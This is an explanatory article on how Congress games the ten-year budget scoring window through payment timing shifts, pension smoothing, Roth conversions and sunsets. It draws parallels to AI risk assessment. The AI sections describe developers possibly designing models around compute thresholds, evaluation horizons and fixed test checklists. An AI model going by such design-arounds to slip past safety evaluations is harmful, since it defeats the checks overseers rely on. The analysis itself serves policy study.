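# Gaming fixed horizons in budget scoring, and the lessons for AI risk assessment

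## How budget scores and AI risk assessments work

A budget score is the official estimate of how much a bill would change federal spending, revenue and deficits. In the United States, a score usually covers ten fiscal years, called the budget window, and the rules of Congress can block a bill because of its score within those years. The rules often don't apply to costs outside the window. Legislators have known this for decades and have sometimes kept costs out of the window by moving a payment a few days, giving a tax cut an expiry date that few people expect to hold, or starting a program late.

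AI risk assessment is newer and looser than budget scoring. A developer, sometimes with outside help, tests a model to judge whether it could contribute to severe harm, such as a large cyberattack, and what precautions it needs. These assessments also have fixed thresholds, time periods and lists of tests. Developers may learn to build and time their models around them, as legislators learned to write laws around the budget window. Whether they do depends a good deal on the details of both procedures.

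### Scorekeepers and baselines

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that Congress created in 1974, writes most scores. The law requires it to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves. It produces 600 to 800 of these estimates a year, plus about 400 for House bills on a fast track for uncontroversial business. For tax legislation, CBO uses figures from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee with members from both chambers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which serves the president, keeps its own tally.

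CBO's estimates are only advisory. Heniff (2012) explains in *Baselines and Scorekeeping in the Federal Budget Process* that, under section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, the House and Senate Budget Committees supply the estimates that determine whether a bill breaks a budget rule. The committees generally adopt CBO and JCT figures but are not required to. The term "scorekeeper" covers the committees, CBO and JCT.

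Scorekeepers measure a bill against a baseline, which is a projection of spending and revenue, and the score is the difference. In an example from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *A Short Primer on the Congressional Budget Office*, a program would cost $100 billion over ten years under the baseline and $90 billion under a new bill, so the bill scores as saving $10 billion. The law requires CBO to use a current-law baseline, in which temporary provisions end on their expiry dates. A current-policy baseline assumes that Congress will renew them. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* describes the Senate's 2025 fight over which of the two to use.

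CBO also estimates each bill as written, without guessing how a later Congress might amend it. A tax cut that ends in year eight is therefore scored as costing nothing in year nine, even if Congress is widely expected to renew it. The convention is defensible, since a nonpartisan agency would struggle to keep its reputation if it forecast future votes. But changing an expiration date in a bill can change its estimated cost by billions of dollars.

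### How a score acquires force

Budget scores affect bills mainly through points of order, which are formal objections that a bill breaks a rule. Saturno and Lynch (2024) stress in *Points of Order in the Congressional Budget Process* that these rules do not enforce themselves, so a member has to raise the objection on the floor. The House usually waives budget points of order in advance, through the special rule that sets the terms of debate. In the Senate, a waiver usually takes 60 of 100 votes, so a bad score hurts a bill mainly there.

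Pay-as-you-go (PAYGO) rules require offsets for new tax cuts and new mandatory spending, which is spending that flows under standing law without a yearly appropriation. The Senate has had a PAYGO rule since 1993. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Budget Enforcement Procedures* (2023), the current version bars a bill that would raise the deficit in the current fiscal year, in the next one, or over the six or eleven years that begin with the current year. Senators raised 66 points of order under the rule between 1993 and the end of 2022, and the Senate waived it 19 times. The Statutory PAYGO Act of 2010 applies after enactment. OMB enters the effects of new laws on five-year and ten-year scorecards, and if a session's laws add up to a net cost, automatic cuts in mandatory programs are supposed to follow.

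Reconciliation is a procedure that lets certain budget bills pass the Senate by simple majority. It starts with a budget resolution, an agreement between the House and Senate that does not become law. The resolution sets spending and revenue levels for a period of years, called the budget window, and may instruct committees to write bills that meet fiscal targets. The Senate can debate a reconciliation bill for only 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it.

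That privilege made reconciliation bills an attractive place to put unrelated provisions. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd complained of 122 unrelated items in a single bill, and the Senate adopted what became known as the Byrd rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six kinds of "extraneous" matter that a senator can have removed, including provisions with no budgetary effect and provisions that touch Social Security. Another kind concerns the budget window. If the provisions in one committee's part of the bill would together increase the deficit in any single year after the window, senators can challenge every provision in that part that raises spending or cuts revenue in such a year. In 2003, for example, when the window ran through 2013, Senator Sessions proposed to end in fiscal 2015 some permanent revenue increases that paid for a package of temporary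 tax cuts. His amendment would have increased deficits in later years, and it fell on a point of order.

### One bill, from draft to floor

For example, a senator might propose a bill that pays rural clinics $10 billion a year in mandatory grants and funds the grants with an excise tax that raises $8 billion a year. Both the grants and the tax would start next fiscal year and have no end date.

Her staff send a draft to CBO and ask for a preliminary estimate. The draft would add $20 billion to deficits over ten years, which is $100 billion of grants less $80 billion of tax. CBO keeps preliminary estimates confidential until a proposal is public, so that committees can compare options before they commit. This also lets drafters see the result and revise before anyone else sees it. Sarin's *Broken Budgeting* quotes a congressional drafter who told the law professors Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck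 that, with a number in advance, "we work back and retrofit the policy to the score."

The staff could make the program pay for itself by cutting the grants to $8 billion a year or raising the tax to $10 billion, but either change would meet opposition. They could instead leave both amounts alone and start the grants in year three.

| Change in the deficit, $ billion | Current year and years 1–5 | Years 1–10 | Year 11 |
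|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | +10 | +20 | +2 |
| Grants start in year 3 | −10 | 0 | +2 |
| Grants start in year 3 and end after year 10 | −10 | 0 | −8 |

With the late start, the bill complies with the Senate's PAYGO rule in every period. The committee approves it, JCT supplies the tax figures, and CBO publishes a formal estimate showing a net deficit effect of zero. Year eleven is still a problem, because CBO also reports whether a bill would raise deficits in later decades, and opponents could invoke the Senate's rule against long-term deficits. If the Senate considers the bill under reconciliation, opponents could also use the Byrd rule to challenge the grants over those $2 billion. An expiry date after year ten removes both objections. By then the clinics will have had eight years to come to depend on the money, and their senators will ask for an extension, which will be scored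 separately in a new window.

### From one year to ten

The window grew largely because short ones proved easy to get around. CBO's estimates covered five years from the start, under the 1974 act, but Congress enforced nothing over that span. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, a 1985 law, set declining annual deficit targets, from $171.9 billion for fiscal 1986 to zero for 1991. Enforcement applied to only one year at a time, through automatic spending cuts if that year's projected deficit missed its target. By October 1990, the projected deficit for fiscal 1991 was $83.3 billion above a target that Congress had already relaxed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Statutory PAYGO Process for Budget Enforcement*, the law would have required cuts of 34.5 percent in defense programs and 31.6 percent in nondefense programs, but Congress changed the law instead.

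Its replacement, the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, dropped the fixed deficit targets as the working test and applied PAYGO over five years. Auerbach (2008), in *Federal Budget Rules*, says the longer period was meant to count a law's future effects and to leave less room for the short-term timing changes that could meet a one-year target. (It is harder to tell how far each set of rules changed budgets, and Auerbach's conclusions on deficits are tentative.) The five-year window covered fiscal 1991 to 1995 and did not at first roll forward. Robert Reischauer, then CBO's director, warned Congress in 1993 that pushing costs past the window would get easier as 1995 approached.

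The Senate's PAYGO rule of 1993 introduced a ten-year test. CBO's own projections and scores covered five years until 1996, according to *Why We Should Stick With A 10-Year Budget Window* by McClelland, who worked at the agency for many years. Budget resolutions were slower to reach ten years. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, they covered one year in the 1970s, three in the 1980s and most often five from the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Resolution* (2024) notes that the law still requires only five, though recent resolutions have covered ten.

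The ten-year window is a compromise. McClelland argues against extending it to twenty years because forecasts that far out are too uncertain. CBO has estimated that, nine times out of ten, the federal deficit five years out should fall within 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) above or below the projection. Extending the trend to twenty years, which McClelland admits is crude, widens the range to 17 percent of GDP either way. The full range would then be 34 percent of GDP, while all federal spending is only about 20 percent. Small differences in assumed growth rates also compound over a longer window.

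That comparison overstates the trouble somewhat, because it concerns the whole deficit. A score is the difference between two projections, and a recession that upsets one will often upset the other by nearly as much. But a score also depends on how states, employers and patients will respond to the bill, which is harder to predict further into the future. *Long-Term Budgeting within the Congressional Budget Process* (Lynch 2019) adds the political difficulty that a future Congress may not support the policy. Anyone scoring a bill's eighteenth year has to assume the law will still be in place as written, though eight or nine later Congresses could have changed it by then.

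However, a short window can leave out costs, and Sarin complains that it also leaves out benefits. Scorekeepers estimated that universal preschool would cost $109 billion over ten years, which is too short a period for any of the children to start work and pay tax. Congress has settled on a partial remedy, in which CBO estimates amounts inside the window and, for later decades, often says only whether deficits would rise. The direction is easier to forecast than the amount, and it is all that is needed to apply the Byrd rule.

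### How developers assess an AI model

The companies that build AI models do most of the risk assessment themselves, and no office like CBO scores the models. The larger companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs. Some governments have added legal duties, and some have institutes that test models themselves, often by agreement with the developer.

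Like the bill, the model in this example is invented. Its developer trains it with 2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps the industry uses to measure computation. Suppose the law requires the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. This model exceeds the threshold, so the requirements apply before anyone has tested what it can do. Computation is only a rough sign of ability, but developers and regulators can estimate it early.

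The framework sets a capability threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Testers cannot reasonably try this on real companies, so they build forty simulated networks and decide beforehand that twenty successful break-ins will count as reaching the threshold. They have six weeks before the planned release. The model breaks into nine networks, so the developer publishes a report and releases it with its ordinary safeguards. If the model had broken into twenty-five, the framework would have called for further measures, perhaps tighter limits on who may use the model, better protection against theft, or a delay.

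Three elements of this case were fixed in advance. The first was a set of thresholds, which included the law's 10²⁶ FLOP, the capability described in the framework, and the score of twenty that testers used to decide whether the model had that capability. The second was the evaluation horizon, the period or stage of a model's life that an assessment covers, which here ended at release. If customers later connect the model to better hacking tools, the result of nine break-ins will no longer describe the system in use. The third was the checklist of forty networks, from which testers can learn little about an attack that none of the forty contains.

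A deficit limit resembles a threshold in an AI risk assessment, and a budget window resembles an evaluation horizon. These similarities are inferred from how the procedures work and are not evidence of how developers behave. The senator's staff had to satisfy an outside scorekeeper, whereas an AI developer may write, run and grade its own test. Anyone can eventually check the forecast for the clinics' grants against the dollars recorded in the Treasury's accounts, but dangerous AI capabilities have no comparable common unit.

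### What counts as a design-around

A design-around is a lawful change to a thing's form or timing that improves its assessed result while largely preserving the effect the assessment is meant to capture. The clinics bill is an example if its drafters moved the start date to improve the score. The change was legal and lowered the ten-year cost by $20 billion, but the program would still cost more each year than its tax brings in. A developer would do something similar by keeping a training run just below a compute threshold and giving the model the same dangerous abilities by a method that does not legally count toward the threshold.

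Fraud differs from gaming because it requires a false statement. A developer who used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and reported half that would be lying to the regulator. Nothing in the clinics bill is hidden, and its text states the start date.

A cost estimate can be wrong without anyone gaming it. The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (2025) lists six sources of uncertainty, including poor data, people's responses to a law, and dependence on some future event. For example, if twice as many clinics apply as CBO expected, the estimate will be too low. CBO aims for the middle of the likely range, so its errors over many bills should include both overestimates and underestimates. A series of costs that all begin shortly after a scoring window closes would be harder to attribute to chance.

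Delays and expiry dates are harder to judge when there is a policy reason for them. The health department may need two years to write regulations and inspect clinics before it can pay anyone. Congress may want recession relief to end with the recession, or a trial program to lapse unless it works. The clinics bill would have the same words and the same score whether its drafters chose the delay because of the inspections or because of the $20 billion. To judge which, one would have to check whether two years matches the work to be done, or whether the date changed after the preliminary estimate came back.

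In 1997 Congress created the Roth individual retirement account, or Roth IRA. A saver in a traditional account deducts contributions from taxable income and pays tax on withdrawals. With a Roth account, the saver pays tax first and withdraws the money tax-free. With $1,000 of wages, a constant tax rate of 25 percent and thirty years of growth at 5 percent, either account leaves the saver with about $3,240. The Treasury receives about $1,080 in thirty years from the traditional account, or $250 immediately from the Roth. At 5 percent interest, those two sums are worth the same today, but a ten-year budget window includes the $250 and not the $1,080.

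The 1997 law also offered tax incentives to move existing savings into the new accounts, which brought forward tax that the Treasury would otherwise have collected years later. As Auerbach recounts, scorekeepers estimated that the Roth IRA would raise revenue within the budget window, while the incentives permanently reduced the present value of tax revenue. He takes the case as a sign that it is difficult, if not impossible, to specify which budget changes are "real". Legislators had an ordinary reason to want the accounts, since savers who expect a higher tax rate in retirement do better to pay the tax now. The accounts also improved the budget score. A reader can learn from the law's text when the money arrives, but not which reason motivated a given legislator, and some may well have had both.

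## Timing shifts across the edge of the budget window

The simplest way to improve a score is to move a payment by a few weeks. The federal fiscal year begins on October 1, so if the budget window closes on September 30, moving a payment to the government from October 15 to September 15 brings the money into the score.

Suppose companies pay the government a $3 billion fee every October 15. A new bill moves one payment, the first that would fall after the budget window, a month earlier and leaves the rest in October.

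| Fee receipts, $ billion | Old schedule | New schedule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Year 10 (last year in the window) | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Year 11 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Year 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The ten-year score improves by $3 billion because scorekeepers count the extra payment in year ten but not the missing one in year eleven. The government gains a month's use of the money, worth about $10 million at 4 percent interest, but under a PAYGO rule the bill's sponsors can use the whole $3 billion to cover new spending.

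Payments also cross the year boundary for innocent reasons. October 1, 2023 was a Sunday, so the government made some fiscal 2024 payments in September, which reduced the 2024 deficit. After correcting for this shift, the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) puts the 2025 deficit $80 billion below the 2024 deficit. The correction is easy because CBO knows the amount of the payments, when they were due and when they were made.

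### The 2015 budget deal

In the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015, Congress raised its limits on annual appropriations by $80 billion over two years and looked for savings to offset the cost. Two of the savings it found were timing shifts at the end of the budget window, which ran from fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2025.

One timing shift involved the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a federal agency that insures private pensions and charges employers a yearly premium. Congress made the 2025 premium due on September 15 and left other years unchanged. According to Groom Law Group's *Congress Passes Budget Deal Affecting DB and Health Plans*, most plans would otherwise have paid on October 15. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Playing By the (Budget) Rules* gives the old date as October 2. Under either date, the change moved the payments from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2025. The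 Committee puts the paper savings at $2.6 billion.

The other involved Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Automatic cuts, known as sequestration, reduce what Medicare pays hospitals and doctors, and the 2015 deal extended them for another year. Normally the extra year of cuts would have run from February 2025 to January 2026, with the last four months in fiscal 2026. Congress instead made the cuts about twice as deep and applied them only in the first six months. That added about $5 billion to the savings in fiscal 2025, but higher payments in the later months would have cancelled the gain by February 2026.

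The two shifts total $7.6 billion, about a tenth of the $75.7 billion in deficit reduction that the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimate of Budgetary Effects of the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015* (late October 2015) shows from the bill's changes to mandatory spending and revenue. Congress had done this before, moving $2.1 billion of Medicare cuts from fiscal 2024 into fiscal 2023 to help pay for a three-month delay in a cut to doctors' fees (Bogie, *Budget Gimmicks Increase Federal Spending and Mask True Costs of Legislation*, 2017).

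### Corporate tax due dates

Congress shifted much larger sums through the corporate income tax. Companies pay it in four instalments, usually in April, June, September and December, and the September one is the last of the federal fiscal year. Congress can raise that instalment for the largest companies and reduce the next one to match. If the September instalment is set at 150 percent of its normal amount, a company that would have paid $100 million on each date pays $150 million in September and $50 million in December, and its total tax stays the same.

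*New estimated tax payment rules*, by Withers, describes an early case from 1991, when Congress extended several expiring tax breaks for six months and covered the $3.2 billion cost by speeding up payments from some corporations. The *Tax Increase Prevention and Reconciliation Act of 2005*, which became law in May 2006, moved some corporate tax payments earlier and others later. Large companies had to pay 105 percent of their September 2006 instalment, but 20.5 percent of the September 2010 instalment was not due until October 1, 2010, sixteen days later than usual and the first day of fiscal 2011. The delay reduced revenue in fiscal 2010, so the drafters presumably thought the money would be more useful in fiscal 2011.

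Later changes were often tiny. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2007) described a proposal to raise the September 2012 instalment from 114.75 percent to 115 percent. Increases like this added up, and by early 2012 large companies faced a September instalment of 174.25 percent in 2014 and 163.75 percent in 2015. The U.S. Congress's explanation of its tax laws lists six acts behind the 2014 figure and seven behind the 2015 figure. These acts include measures on import restrictions against Burma, trade with Haiti and the excise tax on firearms.

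In February 2012 Congress repealed all of these increases at once, and the estimate of the repeal shows how much money they had shifted. The totals below come from the Joint Committee on Taxation's *JCT Estimates H.R. 3630 Conference Report Would Cost $93.2 Billion* (2012). The split between the two instalments is calculated from those totals.

| Effect of the repeal on revenue, $ billion | Fiscal 2014 | Fiscal 2015 | Fiscal 2016 | Sum |
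|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 instalment back to normal | −29.0 | +29.0 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2015 instalment back to normal | 0 | −30.2 | +30.2 | 0 |
| Total | −29.0 | −1.2 | +30.2 | 0 |

At that rate, each quarter of a percentage point added to the 2014 instalment moved a little under $100 million, a convenient amount for offsetting a minor trade bill. The table also shows why the practice was hard to stop. Taking $29 billion out of fiscal 2015 left a shortfall that year, which the second round of increases filled with money from fiscal 2016.

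The choice of years suggests that the drafters were aiming at a five-year PAYGO test. Laws of 2008 raised the 2013 instalment, and laws of 2009 raised the 2014 one. In each case the larger payment fell in the last month of the fifth fiscal year after the current one, which is the last month such a test counts. By 2012, fiscal 2016 was inside both the five-year and ten-year spans, so the repeal showed no net cost over either. Congress used the method again within six months, in August 2012, when it added a quarter of a point to the September 2017 instalment, again at the end of the fifth year.

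### When the money reverses by itself

In all of these cases, the text of the law shows a changed date or schedule. Other policies change no due dates but raise revenue early and lose it later because of how companies and savers respond.

Pension smoothing shifts tax revenue from later years to earlier ones. A company that promises pensions has to set money aside for them, and the amount depends on the interest rate it is legally allowed to assume. To pay $1,000 in twenty years, it needs about $456 today at an assumed 4 percent, but only $312 at 6 percent. When interest rates are low, smoothing lets companies assume a higher rate, closer to past averages, so they contribute less for now. Because contributions are tax-deductible, the companies then pay more tax, and the Treasury's revenue goes up. They still owe the same pensions, though, so later they have to contribute more, deduct more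 and pay less tax.

A 2010 bill helped pay for higher Medicare fees for doctors by letting companies postpone pension contributions. According to Marron's *Gaming the Budget Window*, the change would raise corporate tax revenue by about $6 billion through 2016 and reduce it by about $4 billion from 2017 to 2020. The bill would therefore be scored as raising $2 billion within the window, but it would lose about $2 billion afterwards. Marron adds that the government insures these pensions through the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, so weaker funding also exposes it to larger losses, many of them outside the window.

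Congress used pension smoothing to fund highways in 2012 and again in 2014. GBH's *Congress Pulls a Smooth Maneuver to Make Highway Payments* (2014) reports that the 2014 House bill drew $6.4 billion from smoothing and the Senate version $2.7 billion. Under either bill, about nine months of transport work would use up ten years of extra revenue. These are net figures, and the gains and losses behind them can be much larger. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Pension Smoothing Is Not the Solution to the Highway Trust Fund* cites a CBO estimate of another smoothing proposal from January 2014, which would have raised $16 billion in its first six years and then lost most of it. Congress extended smoothing again in the 2015 budget deal. CBO estimated that the extra tax revenue from the deal's pension provisions would peak at $1.8 billion in 2021 and turn into a loss of $0.9 billion by 2025.

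Roth accounts tax savings up front rather than at withdrawal, so expanding their use can raise revenue at first and lose it over later decades. In 2006 Congress let people with incomes above $100,000 convert traditional accounts into Roth accounts. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Four Timing Gimmicks That Could Disguise Fiscally Irresponsible Individual Tax Reform*, JCT estimated that the change would raise $6.4 billion in the first decade. The Tax Policy Center, a research group, estimated that it would lose over $12 billion in the second decade and another $30 billion in the third. The early revenue helped the package, which also extended tax cuts on dividends and capital gains, avoid a Senate rule that would have required 60 votes.

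Congress used Roth accounts again in January 2013. It needed $24 billion to reduce that year's automatic spending cuts, and got about half of it by letting workers move more of their workplace savings into Roth accounts and pay the tax immediately. Congress's explanation of the law lists this change under the heading "Budget Provision", which suggests that Congress included it for its effect on the budget.

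### Why reversing policies are harder to ban

It is hard to write a rule against pension smoothing, even though analysts on the left and the right objected to it in almost the same words. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (2014) collected complaints from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities and the conservative Heritage Foundation that the practice merely brought forward revenue from later years.

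A scorekeeper can read the old and new dates for the PBGC premium in the bill and disregard the difference. Smoothing has no such dates to compare. Its later losses are spread over many years and depend on interest rates and on when each company catches up. The later losses from Roth accounts depend on when people retire and what tax rates they would have faced. In the Tax Policy Center's estimates, those losses were also several times the early gain, so a scorekeeper could not simply match the two.

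Legislators may have reasons for pension smoothing besides the score, as with the first Roth accounts. Even the Tax Foundation's *Highway Bill Pension Gimmick Primer* describes the 2012 version as a period for pension plans to adjust to low interest rates. That purpose is reasonable, but it becomes less convincing each time Congress extends the period to pay for something else.

A rule that covered every policy with shrinking revenue would catch a lot of ordinary tax reform. Businesses can deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out. If Congress ended this, many would pay more tax at first, and the increase would then shrink somewhat as they claimed the deductions they had kept for later years. The Center on Budget cites a JCT estimate that, for businesses taxed through their owners, the annual revenue gain would fall by about a third from its peak by the end of the window. The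 reform would still be raising money in the final year, so ignoring its revenue would be as misleading as counting all the revenue from a Roth conversion.

Scorekeepers could instead score such policies by present value, which converts later sums into today's money, as the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget has suggested for some bills. The early gain and later loss in the Roth example would then cancel out. But scorekeepers would have to forecast revenue thirty or forty years ahead and choose a discount rate, and a small change in that rate could turn a loss into a gain.

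### The rule of 1987

Congress has twice banned simple date changes. The first ban came in 1987, when the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings targets each covered a single year and moving a payment into the next year could help meet them. Section 202 of the 1987 budget law barred scorekeepers from counting a change in the deficit when a law or regulation transferred "an outlay, receipt, or revenue" between adjacent fiscal years.

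Exceptions made the ban on timing shifts ineffective. Budget Counsel's *Shifts From One Year to Another* traces the ban's drafting. The Senate's version would have disregarded a transfer from one year to another unless the budget committees estimated that it reduced the two years' combined deficit by at least $100 million. It exempted transfers that were a necessary but secondary result of a significant policy change, that provided for contingencies, or that made savings possible through new requirements or greater efficiency. House negotiators kept these exceptions but allowed a transfer to escape the ban if the law making it stipulated that one of them applied.

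A drafter could get around the ban by adding a sentence that claimed an exception. Congress did this for Medicare payment schedules and for NASA's research budget, and in 1989 it claimed an exception for an entire budget act. In one law, it did not name the exception it was relying on. But a senator with a good reason for moving a payment could lose the savings by forgetting the sentence.

Timing shifts continued. In June 1989 the *Washington Post* complained that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was paying staff on September 29 instead of in the first week of October, which moved the cost from fiscal 1990 to fiscal 1989, whose deficit hardly anyone was still watching. The *Post* proposed paying everyone for all of 1990 on September 30. According to Budget Counsel's *Timing Shifts*, Congress repealed section 202 in the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990. The speed-up of corporate tax payments that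 Withers describes came a year later.

### The definition of 2010

The second ban is in the *Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010* and is still law. Section 3(8) defines a timing shift, and a companion clause in the *Congressional Budget Act of 1974* forbids CBO's director from counting one in a PAYGO estimate. Drafters can't claim an exception by adding a sentence to a bill, but the definition of a timing shift is very narrow.

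It covers delaying mandatory spending "from the ninth outyear to the tenth outyear" and moving revenue earlier, from the tenth outyear to the ninth. An outyear is a fiscal year after the budget year, which is the first year in the window, so the ninth outyear is year ten and the tenth is year eleven. For the 2015 budget deal, these were fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026.

The PBGC premium crossed that boundary in the forbidden direction, yet the ban doesn't seem to cover it. Budget accounts treat many fees as negative spending instead of revenue, and CBO's estimate of the 2015 deal lists the jump in premiums under direct spending, the legal term for mandatory spending. On a literal reading, Congress didn't accelerate any revenue. It also didn't delay any outlay, because employers were paying the government.

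The Medicare cuts fall outside the rule for another reason. Concentrating them in six months lowered spending in fiscal 2025 and raised it in fiscal 2026, which has the same effect on the score as delaying a payment. But it changed the amounts paid to doctors and hospitals, not the payment dates. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget identifies this as the gap in the rule, which covers delayed spending but not spending cuts pulled forward into the window.

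The corporate tax shifts accelerated revenue, but most of them moved it from year six into year five. On its five-year scorecard, OMB enters a fifth of a law's total effect in each year, so a $29 billion shift from year six would improve every year by $5.8 billion without falling under the definition.

The table below applies both bans to the cases in this section, ignoring the sentence that would have let a bill avoid the 1987 ban. The results are readings of the statutory wording, not rulings by a scorekeeper.

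| Case | What moved | 1987 rule | 2010 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBGC premium, 2015 | Fee, from year 11 to year 10 | Caught | Missed: counts as negative spending |
| Medicare cuts, 2015 | Spending cuts, from year 11 to year 10 | Probably caught | Missed: no payment date changed |
| Corporate tax instalments of 2014 and 2015 | Revenue, mostly from year 6 to year 5 | Caught | Missed: wrong boundary |
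| Pension smoothing, 2014 | Revenue, from many later years | Missed | Missed |
| Roth conversions, 2006 | Revenue, from later decades | Missed | Missed |

The 2010 definition would cover a corporate instalment moved from year eleven to year ten, or a farm payment delayed from the last September in the window to October. It may have prevented some of these shifts, but they are hard to count because a drafter who knows that a shift won't affect the score has no reason to propose it.

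Attempts to widen the ban have made little progress. The Senate's budget resolution for fiscal 2016 would have kept timing shifts out of cost estimates, but Bogie reports that negotiators dropped the provision before the two chambers adopted a joint version. The budget deal with the premium and Medicare shifts followed later in 2015. The resolution for fiscal 2018 defined a timing shift as a move between any two adjacent years, which would include the corporate tax cases. However, the definition still covered only delayed outlays and accelerated revenues, and it appeared in a section on estimating how major bills affect the economy. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget would extend the PAYGO ban to any policy that moves spending cuts from year eleven to year ten. That should catch both of the 2015 shifts, but lawmakers could still use smoothing and Roth accounts.

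## Sunsets that make lasting policies look temporary

A sunset is a date set in a law for a provision to expire, and the score leaves out every year after it. Legislators who want a policy to last have two reasons to give it a sunset anyway.

A budget resolution often caps the amount that a reconciliation bill may add to deficits over the whole window. If the cap is $350 billion over ten years, sponsors can propose a tax cut that costs $35 billion a year for all ten years, or one that costs $70 billion a year and expires after five.

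| Version | Annual cost | Years in force | Score | Ten-year cost if Congress renews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year tax cut | $35 billion | 10 | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| Five-year tax cut | $70 billion | 5 | $350 billion | $700 billion |

Both versions comply with the cap. The five-year version gives taxpayers twice as much each year, and as it nears expiration, its supporters can warn that taxes are about to go up. Renewing it will cost another $350 billion, but a later Congress will have to find that money in a new budget window.

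The other reason for sunsets is the Byrd rule. A tax cut can satisfy the rule by expiring on the last day of the budget window, so a sunset several years earlier more likely reflects a limit on cost or some purpose unrelated to the score.

### From the 2001 tax cuts to Build Back Better

The Senate passed President George W. Bush's first tax cuts under reconciliation in 2001. The budget resolution allowed about $1.35 trillion of cuts over a window that closed on September 30, 2011. The Senate's version ended every provision on that day to satisfy the Byrd rule. The final law ended them nine months earlier, on December 31, 2010, which removed part of the fiscal 2011 cost from the score and helped the rest fit under the limit. The law sets the expiry date under the heading "Compliance with Congressional Budget Act". The Senate approved the final bill 58 to 33, two votes short of the 60 needed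 to waive the Byrd rule.

In 2003 Bush asked for another $726 billion of tax cuts over ten years. A few Republican senators whose votes he needed refused to go above $350 billion. The drafters kept many of the large items but made them expire early. Lower tax rates on dividends and capital gains lasted through 2008, almost five years before the ten-year window closed. A larger child tax credit and tax relief for married couples applied only in 2003 and 2004, and a faster write-off for business equipment expired at the end of 2004. The bill came in just under the cap. Dennis Hastert, the Speaker of the House, said at the time that the bill could end up costing a trillion dollars because Congress could extend its provisions.

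The 2017 tax act was allowed to add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits over fiscal 2018 to 2027. Congress cut the corporate tax rate permanently, from 35 percent to 21 percent, but ended most of the cuts for individuals after 2025, 21 months before the window closed. The permanent corporate cut could survive the Byrd rule because other permanent provisions, including a slower inflation adjustment for tax brackets, raised money in later years. There was a policy argument for this choice, since companies plan factories over decades and most households do not plan around tax law. But Mick Mulvaney, who ran OMB, said on television in November 2017 that making provisions expire was one way to game the system.

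Democrats did the same in 2021 with their Build Back Better bill, which passed the House in November. It extended a larger child tax credit for one year and funded child care and preschool for six. In December CBO estimated that the bill would add about $0.2 trillion to deficits over ten years as written, and $3.0 trillion if Congress made certain temporary provisions permanent. Joe Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed in an evenly divided Senate, had already complained of budget gimmicks. He announced his opposition nine days after CBO published the larger figure. He also objected to the bill because of inflation, so it is hard to know how much the estimate mattered, but the use of sunsets seems to have hurt the bill's sponsors in this case.

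### The 2025 deductions

The 2025 reconciliation act, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made the expiring tax cuts of 2017 permanent and added new temporary ones. The new cuts include deductions for tips, for overtime pay and for people aged 65 and over, all limited to tax years 2025 through 2028. These three deductions fulfilled promises from President Trump's 2024 campaign. The tip deduction covers up to $25,000 per household, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxation of Tip Income Under the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2026).

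The Joint Committee on Taxation's (2025) year-by-year estimate of the tip provision shows the sunset clearly. The right-hand column in the table below is a rough calculation that holds the cost at its 2028 level, assuming no growth in tips or wages.

| Fiscal year | JCT's estimate of lost revenue, $ billion | If the 2028 cost continued, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
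| 2027 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 2028 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 2029 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| 2030 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 2031 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 2032 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 2033 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 2034 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Total | 31.7 | 74.3 |

There is still a cost in fiscal 2029 because workers will claim the last year's deduction on the returns they file in early 2029. In the second half of the window, from 2030, the cost falls to $0.1 billion a year, which probably comes from another part of the provision that gives owners of beauty businesses a tax credit on their employees' tips. If Congress renews the deduction, the ten-year cost will be more than twice the score.

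JCT's own estimates for permanent versions grow faster because they allow for rising incomes. These estimates are for the House bill, which differed somewhat from the final law. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Permanent House Tax Cuts Come with $5.2 Trillion Price Tag* (2025) lists the tip deduction at $40 billion through 2028 and $112 billion if permanent, the overtime deduction at $124 billion and $339 billion, and the deduction for older people at $66 billion and $150 billion. For the final law, JCT put the overtime deduction at $89.6 billion, with no cost after fiscal 2029. That estimate has no separate figure for the deduction for older people because JCT combined it with the end of the personal exemption, a much larger change that raises revenue.

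CBO published an estimate for the whole law in August 2025, a month after Trump signed it. According to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, making ten temporary tax provisions permanent would add $858 billion to deficits through 2034. That would raise the law's total cost from $4.1 trillion to $5.0 trillion. The ten provisions include the new deductions for individuals, a higher cap on the deduction for state and local taxes, a write-off for new factories and a credit for clean fuel.

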